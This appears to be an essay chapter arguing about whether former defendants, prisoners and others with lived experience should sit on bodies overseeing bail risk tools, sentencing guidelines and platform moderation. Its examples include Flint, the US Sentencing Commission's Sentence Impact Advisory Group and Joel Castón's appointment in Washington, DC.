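Wylie distinguishes a person's social location from a standpoint. A location is a position in a structure of power, and it affects what someone sees and which ideas they have for making sense of it. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how that position shapes knowledge, which people have to work to gain. A man who has been through five bail hearings has the location. He comes closer to a standpoint if he has compared his hearings with other people's and worked out why the court treats missed dates as a sign of flight, even though half of those absences were caused by a missed bus.

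Wylie's main illustration is Blanche, the heroine of Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, a Black domestic worker who solves a murder in the white family that employs her. Her employers think she is stupid, so they talk freely in front of her, and she checks what she overhears with other domestic workers. She also has to read her employers' characters accurately to keep her job, but they don't need to understand her. The same need to understand others might explain why British benefit claimants predicted other people's views better than other people predicted theirs.

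Wylie's example from archaeology is better evidence than a novel, which can only show how the mechanism might work. Research on gender in that field came largely from women in the first generations in which women made up more than 20% of archaeologists. Nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any link with feminism. Most of them had not come with a theory to prove, and Wylie thinks that having women in a male profession was enough to make some archaeologists question assumptions about men's and women's roles.

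Knowledge from lived experience has limits. Drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, Wylie notes that disadvantaged people often lack education and information. Workers in a Mexican export factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but not why the company moved there from West Virginia. A defendant is in a similar position because he sees only his own case.

Critics can accept all of this and still deny that anyone needs a seat. They can argue that a researcher who interviewed 200 defendants could tell the board more than any single member could. The critics are right when the board already knows what to ask. If it wants to know how many people missed a hearing because the letter went to an old address, it needs a survey, because one member's account can't show how common the problem is.

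But somebody has to think of the questions to ask. The last of the welfare surveys could not show what claimants cared about besides speed and accuracy. The archaeologists changed their field because they could choose what to study, which they could not have done by answering a colleague's questionnaire. Reviews also change as they go along, and an interview from six months earlier would not cover an idea first raised at a meeting. If an official suggests there that the court should send reminders by text message, a member who has been in jail can point out that the jail took his phone.

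The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, supports the claim about knowledge but makes the case for a seat less certain. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò recounts in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) that the city changed its water source in April 2014, and a month later residents were reporting discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later issued a report on lead that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the report was wrong.

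The residents noticed the fault first, but they had no seat in the department and could not have proved their case without a laboratory. One resident on a departmental board might have raised the alarm sooner, or might have lost the argument to fifty scientists. People with this kind of knowledge need to see the documents, put questions on the agenda and get help from someone who can test their suspicions. A vote would add little, because what they know affects decisions by persuading others.

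### A stake in the outcome

The argument from stake does not depend on whether a defendant has anything to teach the board:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. Decisions about an algorithm affect the people it scores.
3. Therefore those people should be able to influence decisions about it.

The opening premise is the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace to a maxim in Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form. He thought it was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward consequences. One was that people who pay more tax might deserve more say over spending. A friend in Latin America had also told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in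 American elections because those elections affected them so much.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that sort of conclusion. In a 2007 article, he argued for including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, a position he restates in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011). This would include nearly everybody, so the natural result is a worldwide democracy in which everyone may vote on everything.

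On this reading, the principle gives the defendant no special claim to a seat, because the decision also affects taxpayers, who pay for the jail, victims, who may meet the accused in the street, and neighbours, who run the risk of a new offence. Goodin thinks it harmless to include people with nothing at stake, because they would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Relying on this is much less safe on a small board. If one affected member sat with eight colleagues who each tossed a coin, the majority would side with that member only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

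One answer to the objection is to rank the stakes. In *Equity, Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, the political theorist Mark Warren limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how far the decision affects their interests. A defendant jailed for three months can lose his job and his home, while a taxpayer loses a few cents, so the defendant has a much stronger claim.

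Ranking people by their stake does not put the defendant above everyone else, however. A woman whose violent former partner goes home on bail may have as much at stake as he does. A body that gives defendants a seat because of their stake will find it hard to refuse one to victims. Neighbours have a less clear case, since any one of them is unlikely to be harmed, but the harm could be serious.

Another problem is that a person who has lived through a decision often won't be affected by the next one. A former defendant's case is over, and the people with the most at stake are those police will arrest next year, whom nobody can identify yet. Goodin discusses a similar difficulty with children and future generations, who cannot vote. His solution is a guardian, usually someone close to them, who must know what is in their interests and be willing to act on it.

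A former defendant could be good at protecting the interests of future defendants. His claim to a seat would then rest on his knowledge and sympathy rather than on his own stake. A board would have to check that knowledge, because experience that seems similar may not help, as with people in the British welfare survey who had claimed other benefits.

A stake in a decision does not always call for a vote. Fung and Gray's forms of influence also include a right to speak, trade union membership and even a legal duty on the decision-maker to consider people's interests. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them. Applied strictly, it could remove people whom most boards want to keep, such as a statistician or law professor who is not affected by the decision.

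### Nobody should judge their own cause

Many people would instead say that the more someone has to gain or lose from a decision, the less we should trust them to make it. Lawyers have an old maxim for this, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "nobody should be a judge in their own cause". In *Including the Unaffected*, the political theorist Michael Frazer distinguishes two kinds of impartiality. People with nothing at stake have natural impartiality, because they have no reason to favour anyone, while people with a stake can manage only artificial impartiality, by trying to judge as though they had none.

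An oversight body usually decides whether a court should keep using a tool, rather than ruling on a member's own case. A man whose case closed three years ago gains little from that decision unless police arrest him again. But a man still awaiting trial should take no part in any decision that could affect his release.

The maxim is also a poor guide to how institutions work. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls it a misleading half-truth. Many American legislators set their own salaries and draw their own districts, and Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether they are too biased to hear a case. Vermeule argues that impartiality competes with expertise, independence and motivation, so designers of institutions should seek the best overall balance of risks rather than the greatest possible protection against bias. Even Frazer, who wants to give unaffected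 people more power, admits that they tend to know less about the dispute, have little reason to work hard at it and may be easier to corrupt.

People with a stake in the outcome already sit on oversight bodies. Cambridgeshire's police ethics panel invited applications from professionals in policing and criminal justice, and some companies' review boards include managers from the company that uses the algorithm. The table compares a lived-experience member with other possible members of a body that reviews a bail tool.

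| Possible member | What this person could gain or lose | A reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Former defendant, case closed | Satisfaction, or better treatment after another arrest | Declare the case and its outcome |
| Defendant awaiting trial | Release or detention | Wait until the case ends |
| Prosecutor | Leverage over jailed defendants, and blame if a released one commits a serious crime | Take no part in reviewing cases from the same office |
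| Police representative | A tool that officers want, and the reputation of the force | Advise on the force's own systems without voting |
| Employee of the company that sells the tool | Sales and a salary | Answer questions without holding a seat |

The vendor's employee has the most direct financial interest, which recurs with every contract. The prosecutor's interest is less obvious but may distort a decision more. Only mistaken releases come to light, so a cautious prosecutor has good reason to prefer a tool that recommends jail too often. It would be odd to disqualify the former defendant for bias but treat the prosecutor as neutral.

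Research on juries somewhat supports treating people with lived experience the same as other candidates for a seat. The legal scholar James Binnall used a standard questionnaire to measure people's leanings before a trial. According to Harvard Magazine's *Should Convicted Felons Serve on Juries?*, people with felony convictions leaned towards the defence, but not significantly more or less than law students did. Law enforcement staff leaned just as strongly towards the prosecution. In simulated jury service, people with convictions recalled more facts of the case and spoke for longer than the other jurors.

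Most American jurisdictions bar people with felony convictions from juries but let police officers serve, a policy Binnall criticises in *Cops and Convicts* (2018). Binnall's earlier *A Field Study of the Presumptively Biased* notes that courts question police officers and crime victims individually and remove only those who seem biased. The questionnaire Binnall used is about criminal trials, so it can't show how anyone would judge the features of a bail tool. But an oversight body could screen everyone who wants a seat in the same way, including professors.

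Frazer describes another approach, from private arbitration. Each side appoints an arbitrator whom nobody expects to be neutral, and those two arbitrators choose a neutral chair. A bail panel could seat a former defendant and a prosecutor on the same terms and let them agree on a chair with no stake. Frazer also holds that unaffected people should have power over a decision only if the affected people consent. On police ethics panels, by contrast, a commissioner picks the members. The people whom police stop or scan can vote for the commissioner but have no separate say in who sits on the panel.

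### Who can speak for a group?

The argument from representation applies only in some circumstances:

1. A group needs representatives who share its experience if it distrusts the people in charge, or if it has not yet worked out what it wants on a new issue.
2. Many people whom algorithms assess are in that situation.
3. Therefore the bodies that oversee those algorithms should include members who share their experience.

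In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Jane Mansbridge (1999) answered the title's question with "a contingent 'yes'". The paper is about descriptive representation, in which representatives resemble the people they represent. The resemblance can be visible, such as skin colour, or come from shared experience. A legislator who used to farm is, to that extent, a descriptive representative of farmers.

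Critics have long asked where this would stop, and whether left-handed people should have seats too. Mansbridge replies that it depends on what the assembly is doing. When members deliberate, they need someone who can speak for each group with something useful to add, so left-handers should take part in a discussion of surgical instruments. When members vote on conflicting interests, each group should have influence in proportion to its numbers, but a right-handed representative who fears losing the next election can give left-handers that influence.

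Mansbridge illustrates distrust with the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to put equality between the sexes into the US Constitution. In 1970 Birch Bayh, its main ally in the Senate, suggested a different wording, which the amendment's supporters rejected because they thought it weaker. They distrusted Bayh, all the more after a young man on his staff reportedly called them "hysterical". Uncertainty about the meaning of the original wording later helped defeat the amendment. Mansbridge thinks a powerful woman senator might have persuaded the supporters to accept Bayh's wording, which is plausible but impossible to test.

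In 1993, Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the Senate, objected to a minor amendment that renewed a patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. She changed enough votes to defeat it. Mansbridge believes that without her it would have passed unnoticed. The issue was new, so no survey of her constituents would have asked about design patents, and she had almost certainly never mentioned them in her campaign.

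Bail tools fit both conditions fairly well. Many defendants have reason to distrust the court, and most have never heard of a Release Conditions Matrix, so they can't have a settled opinion about it. To decide which groups qualify, Mansbridge suggests asking whether a group has fewer members in office than chance would produce, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether more powerful groups have ever deliberately kept them out. In the United States, people with felony convictions easily meet the last test, because the law still keeps most of them off juries.

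The difficulty is that one person's case does not represent the whole group. Defendants who were released and defendants who stayed in jail may agree about very little, and the welfare surveys found wide disagreement among claimants.

Mansbridge considers the greatest drawback of descriptive representation to be essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share an essential identity that nobody else can understand. Her remedy is to have several representatives who disagree. She argues that two Black members of Congress represented Black Americans better together than either could have alone. One was a committee chairman who would not back the Congressional Black Caucus's budget, and the other was a fierce critic of American foreign policy. One person is in theory enough to bring a fact into a discussion, but people may need allies before they will voice an unpopular view, and others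 may need to hear it more than once before they believe it is widely held.

Even several members would lack the authority of Mansbridge's legislators, who may follow their own judgement because voters chose them and can replace them. An official usually appoints a lived-experience member, and defendants can't remove a member who misrepresents them. Such a member can tell a board how a proposal looks to someone who has been in jail, but has no authority to agree to it on behalf of everyone else who has been in jail.

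### The people who reach the room

Táíwò's essay raises the harder problem that the people who get seats are often the least typical of their group. It opens with a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered to give Táíwò a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor whose parents came to the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and he did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that made his life so different from the lives in the story were also the reason he was on the phone with her.

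Táíwò argues that wherever power is concentrated, the people whom injustice harms most rarely reach the rooms where others make decisions, because they are more likely than others to be in prison, short of work or without internet access. Those who do get there differ systematically from the people they are supposed to speak for. If everyone else defers to them, the result is elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

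Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants stay in jail until trial, and that those who are released are four times as likely as those who are jailed to apply for a seat on a bail panel. Then only one applicant in seven will have been jailed until trial, and a panel picked at random from the applicants would consist mostly of people who were released. This matters because, in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who had received a good result from an algorithm judged it less harshly.

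Táíwò accepts that such people may well know more than anyone else present, and he does not conclude that they should stay away. He objects only to treating who is in the room as fixed and then deferring to them. The first lesson for an oversight body is to ask for a particular experience. A criterion such as "held in jail before trial in this county within the past five years" would exclude many people who would qualify under "lived experience", the category in Bedfordshire's draft terms. The body should also compare its applicants with the court's records to see who has not applied.

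Members should also have the time and money to find out what happened to other people, as the Flint residents did when they collected samples from their neighbours. Their colleagues should question their claims as they would a statistician's. Táíwò, who writes that "oppression is not a prep school", doubts that suffering teaches people much and thinks deference allows everyone else to avoid responsibility.

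Táíwò's advice is hard to combine with Wylie's. A defendant who has worked out a standpoint, and can explain how the court misreads missed hearings and defend that view against a professor, is probably unusual. The more a board looks for such people, the less typical its members will be. No single appointment can solve this, so a board would do better to choose members for what they can notice and explain, and survey defendants to find out what most of them think.

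### Does acceptance matter if the tool is wrong?

The argument from legitimacy is about everyone outside the room:

1. People accept rules more readily when people like them helped to make them.
2. Courts and welfare offices depend on people's cooperation, for example in coming back for trial.
3. Therefore seats for people with first-hand experience help these systems to work.

Mansbridge makes a version of this claim for groups that have suffered discrimination, and says that seeing their own members in office can strengthen their attachment to the political system. She cites evidence on a related question, whether people contact their representatives, and the results vary by group. Claudine Gay found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if that person was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such difference. Defendants might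 not respond like either group, and many would never learn who sat on the panel.

Even if they did respond, they could be accepting a wrong decision. The emergency manager who led Flint's change of water supply was African American, like many of the city's residents. If residents had trusted him for that reason, they would have gone on drinking the water. A former defendant on a panel could likewise make a bad bail tool look acceptable and so help keep it in use. Mansbridge recognises this danger, quoting a Black member of Congress who said that Black voters were so loyal to their representatives that they did not watch what those representatives did.

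Defenders can reply that people sometimes have good reason to accept a decision they think is mistaken. Goodin distinguishes the penalties that make people obey a law from the moral force that a law has when a legitimate authority made it. A defendant may owe more respect to conditions of release that people like him had a fair chance to change, even if they lost the argument. But if the panel's members could not have changed anything, he has no more reason to accept the conditions than he would without the panel, which has only made the conditions look more legitimate. A body can publish what its lived-experience members objected to and what it changed as a result, so that outsiders can judge whether those members had a real chance to change its decisions.

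### A hearing, advice or a vote

The argument that affected people have a stake in the decision supports giving a hearing to every group that a tool could seriously harm, and requiring the oversight body to reply. A hearing suits this purpose because there are far more affected people than seats, and because victims as well as defendants have a claim.

The argument from knowledge supports an advisory role for people who have lived through such a decision. To notice an unexpected fault, they may need to ask questions nobody else has thought of, so they have to be present throughout the review and see the documents. The argument from representation also supports an advisory role, filled by several members with different experiences, particularly when a tool is new or the people it assesses distrust the court.

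The case for a vote is strongest when people agree on the facts but still disagree about what to do. A statistician can estimate how many people a court would have to jail to prevent one missed hearing, but can't say how many would be too many. Defendants and victims have as good a claim as any expert to vote on that question, because they have a stake in the answer. That claim belongs to the group, so the group should be able to choose or remove the member who votes on its behalf. The argument from legitimacy does not justify any of these powers by itself, but it is a reason not to call a seat a vote when the body can only advise.

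## Who should oversee the tools used in bail and sentencing?

An oversight body's advice and votes affect only the decisions it is free to make, and officials have often chosen a bail tool long before anyone reviews it. The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, reports in *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)* that at least 60 US jurisdictions use such tools. About a quarter of Americans live somewhere that would score them after an arrest. The legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe argues that the communities most affected by these tools had little say in adopting them.

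### How heavily policed communities lose their say

A jurisdiction usually gets a tool someone else built, adopts it for its courts and then oversees its use. In *The Democratizing Potential of Algorithms?*, Okidegbe (2022) argues that this often happens without any input from the racially marginalised communities whose members the tools affect most. In a February 2020 talk, *When They Hear Us*, Okidegbe said that most jurisdictions using algorithms in criminal justice had chosen privately owned ones. In those places, a company picks the features the tool uses to score people, and those people can't vote the company out.

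Jessica Eaglin, a law professor who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2021, finds three levels of exclusion in it. Affected communities don't help build the tool, so its designers may produce one that especially harms those communities. They also lose influence over bail policy in general, just as local campaigns against cash bail have begun to succeed. Finally, detention weakens the communities. In the talk, Okidegbe described how mass incarceration takes away the votes, money and social ties that people would need to change the policy.

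Places from New York City to Sacramento have passed or considered laws that require public oversight before officials adopt a risk assessment tool. The usual methods are focus groups, public hearings and appointed citizen boards. In Eaglin's account, Okidegbe objects that these methods collect opinions after the fact and leave officials to decide first whether to have a tool at all. A resident can explain at a hearing why people on her street miss court dates, and the county can still sign the contract for the tool. Arnstein would have called this tokenism, and Okidegbe thinks it does further harm by making the tool look legitimate.

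Okidegbe proposes local bail reform commissions with the power to adopt, implement and oversee pretrial tools. Their members would include Black people with a direct connection to incarceration or crime, and the rules would have to stop technical experts from dominating the commissions. In an earlier version, described in more detail in the 2020 talk, former prisoners and victims of crime would write the formula with technical experts. The community members alone would control a "harm reduction" component, made up of reasons not to detain someone, such as being the main carer of a young child.

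That component would change what the tool measures. The shoplifter at the bail hearing scored 2 for a new arrest, or about a 15% chance. If a court wants to do more good than harm, it should jail him only if the harm of a new offence, multiplied by that chance, exceeds the harm of jailing him. The offence would therefore have to be nearly seven times as harmful as the detention. Existing tools estimate the 15% but leave out the harm of detention, which former prisoners and their relatives know first-hand. Keeping the two estimates separate would also protect the accuracy of the prediction, because caring for a child would count against detention without changing his estimated chance of arrest.

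Okidegbe also thinks that community members could improve the tools' predictions. Some tools use arrest records, which she said in a talk predict pretrial crime less accurately for Black defendants, partly because police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others. Residents may know which arrests reflect police patrols more than crime. But she also said that moving power towards these communities would matter even though it might not change outcomes, because wealthier and whiter communities have controlled the system until now.

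In 2020 she thought that algorithms were here to stay and that criticism alone was becoming unsustainable. According to a note to the published talk, her position has since evolved, and she is more doubtful in the 2022 article. She concludes there that the shift of power she prescribes may be incompatible with what reformers want from algorithms. She expects reformers to complain that a commission's tool would be less accurate by their technical standard, and judges to refuse to use a tool that residents had built. Some critics would fear that ordinary people would demand harsher punishment, which the tools were supposed to restrain. The affected communities might also reject the plan, because a score based on other people's records conflicts with judging each person individually.

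### Adjusting a tool or refusing it

For Eaglin, this resistance proves Okidegbe's point. If so many people would reject community control, Eaglin argues, algorithmic bail decisions are incompatible with racial justice, and choosing an algorithm may have been the mistake. Eaglin writes that there are other ways to reduce incarceration, and that the people most affected have already begun to imagine many of them. But reformers' resistance would make a commission hard to set up; it doesn't show that a tool under the commission's control would treat Black defendants badly. Eaglin has a stronger argument in asking why reform should start with an algorithm.

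The Bail Project opposes any use of these tools to help decide whether someone goes to jail before trial. It objects that they count every missed hearing alike, whether the defendant went into hiding or couldn't find childcare. It also objects that old marijuana convictions still raise a score in places that have since legalised the drug. The charity would help defendants with transport, treatment and housing, and have judges hear real evidence about each person.

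An oversight body with the power to adjust a tool could address some of these problems. It could remove the marijuana convictions, or rebuild the score after asking court clerks to record why people missed their hearings. But no adjustment would satisfy someone who believes that a court should never jail a legally innocent person because of what similar people did.

If a member with that belief sits on a body that can only adjust the tool, she can speak against it and publish a dissent, but she can't propose ending it. Voting against a new version leaves the old one in use. If she votes for the less harmful version, the public record will show a former defendant choosing between two versions of a bail tool rather than opposing its use. Some people will reasonably refuse such a seat, and the body will then hear mostly from those who are willing to accept the tool.

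A body that reviews bail tools should therefore be able to recommend using none, both before the jurisdiction buys one and whenever the contract is up for renewal. It would also have to consider what would happen without the tool. Defenders of algorithms argue that without them, judges make arbitrary and often racially biased decisions, and Okidegbe accepted in the talk that racial inequity exists with or without algorithms. No one can assume that most defendants want the tools abolished, because the bail survey did not cover that question.

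### Sentencing guidelines as a scoring rule

Two recent attempts to include people who have served sentences concern sentencing guidelines, which judges use after a conviction. Under the federal guidelines, a crime has an offence level, which rises or falls with facts such as the money lost or the defendant's role. The court combines the final level with a category for the defendant's criminal history to find an advisory range, according to JD Supra's *2026 Proposed Amendments To The Federal Sentencing Guidelines*. As with a bail tool, facts about a person become points, the points determine a result in a grid, and the judge may depart from that result.

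The features can go out of date in the same way. The guidelines set longer sentences for methamphetamine if a laboratory has measured its purity, because high purity used to suggest that a dealer was high up in the supply chain. Judge Edmond Chang, who chairs the federal judiciary's Criminal Law Committee, explained at the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) that purity no longer indicates a dealer's rank. It now exceeds 90% even in street sales, so the sentence depends largely on whether the local authorities test their samples. Jami Johnson of the Tribal Issues Advisory Group gave the example of an addicted person who sells slightly less than 5 grams, whose base offence level is about 12 if the court treats the drug as a mixture and 22 if it goes by the pure drug. Judges seem to have noticed the problem, since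 fewer than a third of methamphetamine defendants receive a sentence within the guideline range.

The comparison with a bail tool is inexact because a bail score is a prediction, which a statistician can check by counting rearrests among released people. A guideline range is mostly a judgement about how much punishment a crime deserves, and data on later events cannot show that level 22 is the right level for a crime. The nearest equivalent in bail is the local grid of release conditions, which also reflects a choice about how to treat people. If the case for giving affected people a vote is strongest on questions that data cannot settle, it is stronger for sentencing guidelines than for the points in a bail score.

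### Nine advisers without a vote

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, announced a Sentence Impact Advisory Group in April 2025 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). The group would have no voting or policymaking authority. When the commission named the group's members that August, its chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, said that none of the commissioners had experienced a single day in prison (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025).

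The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Impact Advisory Group Charter* limits the group to nine members, each of whom must have been sentenced for a federal offence or be a relative of someone who was. The group's main task is to give the Commission its views on priorities and proposed amendments as they relate to sentenced people. It is also supposed to pass information to prisoners and their families, and to advise the Commission on how to handle petitions from defendants who want a guideline changed. Members serve three-year terms, but three of the first nine received one-year terms and three received two-year terms so that the terms would not all end at once.

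The Commission keeps firm control of the advisory group. It appoints the members, chooses a chair it can remove at any time, and may suspend or amend any provision of the charter. In an email from FAMM (2025), which campaigns on sentencing, a member of the advisory group told supporters that she would be one of "nine voting members", but the members' votes only decide what position the group takes.

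The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice Seeking Applications for 2025 Sentence Impact Advisory Group* (2025) invited anyone eligible to apply by sending a letter of interest and a résumé. The Commission said it wanted a mixture of offences, sentences, places and backgrounds. The nine people it chose include one who served 20 years and another who served a year and a day. But three use the title "Dr", one is the president of FAMM, and another is a lawyer who helped pass criminal justice legislation and was in the Oval Office when President Trump signed it. Táíwò would recognise this pattern. It is sensible to ask for a résumé when members will have to read hundreds of pages of proposals, but doing so also favours people who have done well since prison.

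### What the group told the Commission

In its first year, the group submitted a written comment on the proposals of December 2025, and four of its members testified at hearings in February and March 2026. The written comment takes up about 32 of the 1,251 pages in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Comment on Proposed 2026 Amendments* (2026), about as many as the comment from the victims' advisory group.

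Adam Clausen, who had served 20 years of a 213-year sentence, told the February hearing that methamphetamine sentences were already very high and should come down. One commissioner asked whether people think about the details that add points to a sentence before they commit a crime. Clausen said the vast majority do not, and that most people he had met in prison were there because of addiction. He had dealt with thousands of prisoners, so his account is useful evidence about people who broke the law. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because people deterred by the threat of a longer sentence would not have been in prison for him to meet. Another commissioner then asked for research showing that increases of the size under discussion deter crime, and no one on the panel named any.

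Reeves, who had recently sentenced a 51-year-old man whose guideline range was 360 months, asked Clausen how the first day in prison differs from the tenth year. Clausen replied that other prisoners had felt almost guilty telling him about terms of six months or six years, and that they had taught him that a sentence of any length is significant to the person and the family. The commissioners could have heard this from an occasional witness, without creating a standing group. The group's work on the rules is better evidence of what it adds.

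The career offender rule lengthens sentences for people with two earlier convictions for violent or drug offences. In March, the lawyer David Safavian called it a "Magic 8-Ball" because state laws differ so much on what counts (*Testimony of David H. Safavian, Esq*, 2026). Breaking into a vending machine, for example, is burglary in Oklahoma but not in Virginia. Safavian's group wanted judges to stop using the "categorical approach", in which they compare the legal definitions of crimes and ignore what the defendant did. The judges' committee also wanted to rely on it less, so on this point first-hand experience and professional training led to much the same conclusion. Safavian also said that prosecutors sometimes charge people whom traffickers have coerced into crime, a problem the Justice Department had not raised directly.

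Shaneva McReynolds, the president of FAMM, drew on her family's experience when she asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to widen Zones B and C of the sentencing table (McReynolds, 2026, *Testimony of Dr. Shaneva D. McReynolds*). In these zones, a judge can replace some or all of a prison term with supervision outside prison. An abusive partner had tricked her daughter into carrying a suitcase containing 17 kilograms of marijuana. The daughter received a year of supervised release, and probation officers came to the house during family gatherings. A relative knows details like this that a judge may not, and they bear on whether supervision is a real punishment. They can't show how many other defendants would do as well at home. In comments that the Commission published in March (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026), the judges' committee opposed the wider zones but encouraged the Commission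 to examine whether the data supported a smaller change.

### Seven amendments in twenty minutes

The Commission voted on 16 April 2026. Reeves told everyone who had taken part that "if you spoke to the Commission during this cycle, you were heard." The commissioners then adopted seven amendments without discussion in a twenty-minute meeting, according to the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026). Among other changes, the amendments adjusted the guidelines for inflation, removed 26 rarely used provisions and simplified the rules for people convicted on several counts. The Commission did not vote on the main subjects of the group's testimony, which were wider zones, the career offender rule, methamphetamine and credit for rehabilitation after an offence. Bishop (2026), in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, reported that the Commission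 had declined to act on the more transformational changes.

This doesn't prove that the group had no influence. The practitioners' and tribal groups had also asked for lower methamphetamine sentences and did not get them, and the judges' committee had opposed a new guideline that the Commission adopted. Members may have changed how commissioners think about proposals that will come back another year, or helped to stop something worse. Safavian said the group had considered opposing the career offender amendments altogether because it feared they would bring more people under the rule. But no commissioner explained at the meeting why the larger proposals did not advance, so outsiders can't tell whether commissioners rejected the group's arguments or never discussed them.

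An exchange at the February hearing shows how a list of options can limit advisers. Reeves asked David Patton, who chairs the defence lawyers' advisory group, why the group had not proposed treating methamphetamine like powder cocaine, which would lower sentences further. Patton thought that made a lot of sense, but said "we didn't dare to dream", because the group had been responding to the proposals on offer. If experienced lawyers ask for less than they think right because it isn't among the options, a former prisoner with less standing may well do the same.

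In late 2026 the Sentence Impact Advisory Group still had only an advisory role. In August the U.S. Sentencing Commission had proposed adding it to the list of standing advisory groups in the Commission's rules. The *Proposed Amendment to the Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026) classes this change as clerical. Comments closed on 26 October. The proposal would also let advisory groups and the public suggest priorities before the Commission draws up its yearly agenda, which might have helped Patton. The Commission would also publish minutes of private meetings, but without the commissioners' deliberations.

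The same document would give more access to people who already have a good deal of it. One representative of the judges' committee and one of the federal defenders could attend meetings, receive the commissioners' policy papers, join their deliberations and question witnesses, but not vote. The Justice Department already has an ex officio commissioner. The proposal includes no similar role for the sentenced people's group or the victims' group. Such a role would suit the argument from knowledge better than five minutes of testimony. A vote would matter too, because an amendment needs the support of four of the five voting commissioners, so any two of them can block it.

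### The dispute over Joel Castón

Washington, DC, has its own sentencing guidelines and commission, and a former prisoner could be a voting member of the commission. In late 2023 the chairman of the DC Council, Phil Mendelson, proposed Joel Castón for the commission. Castón had served 27 years for a murder he committed as a teenager. While still in jail, he had been elected to a neighbourhood commission, which made him the first prisoner in the city to win public office.

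The US Attorney for the District, Matthew Graves, whose office prosecutes most serious crime there, objected in a letter to the council. Graves (2024) wrote that neither Castón's work in jail nor "his lived experience as an incarcerated person" made him an expert in sentencing policy. Graves also thought the guidelines were already too lenient. In 2022, 27% of people convicted of a felony received probation and another 17% received a short jail term, and 91.6% of felony sentences were consistent with the guidelines. A staff member of The Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass incarceration, already sat on the commission, but no police officer did. The organisation featured Castón's story on its website, and Graves expected him to take its side.

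The letter's most serious charge was about Castón's honesty. He had claimed in court for nearly ten years that he was innocent before he admitted the murder. In 2021 a judge refused to release him early, citing his "willingness to commit actual perjury repeatedly", most recently in 2014.

The council postponed its vote in January 2024. According to WTOP's *Mendelson defends nomination of formerly incarcerated man to DC sentencing commission* (2024), Mendelson replied that the commission itself had asked for a "returning citizen", the local term for a former prisoner. He said this seemed to be best practice and an emerging trend in other states. The Sentencing Project called it unreasonable to suggest that experience of the system was irrelevant to sentencing, and noted that Minnesota now requires its guidelines commission to include a person with a felony conviction.

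Graves was partly right about expertise. Serving 27 years teaches a person what a long sentence does to someone, but very little about whether shorter sentences would increase robbery in Washington. But Graves relied on the same kind of knowledge when he argued for a police seat on the grounds that officers have "a front-row seat to the revolving door". Prisoners see what happens to people before officers see them back on the street. If first-hand experience qualifies officers to advise on sentences, it is hard to see why prisoners' experience should count for nothing. Graves's office and the public defenders also had representatives on the commission, so it had never consisted of neutral experts.

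The perjury finding is a better objection, and The Sentencing Project's statement did not address it. Other members can recalculate a statistician's figures, but they may have to take a former prisoner's word for what happened in a cell. A record of lying under oath therefore matters more for this kind of seat than for most. This is an argument against appointing Castón, but not against appointing another former prisoner. It is also a reason to appoint more than one, since they could check each other's accounts.

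The council appointed Castón on 6 February 2024, with twelve of its members in favour (The Washington Times, 2024). He became one of the sentencing commission's 12 voting members and the first to have served time in prison, according to WTOP's *DC Council appoints formerly incarcerated man to criminal sentencing commission* (2024). Unlike the nine federal advisers, he could vote on guidelines, but he had no colleague with similar experience to support or correct him. The federal advisers can compare what they went through before they take a position.

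Minnesota's rule would have narrowed the argument in Washington. When the law reserves a seat for someone with a felony conviction, the legislature has already decided that such a person belongs on the commission, so opponents have to explain what is wrong with the particular nominee.

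## What could content moderators add to platform oversight?

Content moderators make decisions about other people's posts, often hundreds of times a day. Joel Castón, by contrast, had served a sentence but never imposed one. If moderators have a claim to a seat on an oversight body, it is mainly because they know how the rules work in practice, and much less because they have suffered under them.

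### What the filter leaves to people

*Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes how algorithms on large platforms categorise posts and act on some automatically, while unclear or especially sensitive cases go to human moderators. The algorithms recognise patterns or compare posts with a database, so they often fail when a post's meaning depends on context. For example, a thumb and forefinger joined in a circle is a sign of approval in the United States but an insult in Brazil.

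A filter can remove posts that follow the rules and miss posts that break them. Suppose users upload a million posts, 10,000 of which break the rules, and the filter removes 12,000 posts, 9,000 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, is 75%, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it caught, is 90%. It has wrongly removed 3,000 posts and missed 1,000 that broke the rules. Engineers can make the filter more cautious about removing posts, but it will then usually miss more that break the rules.

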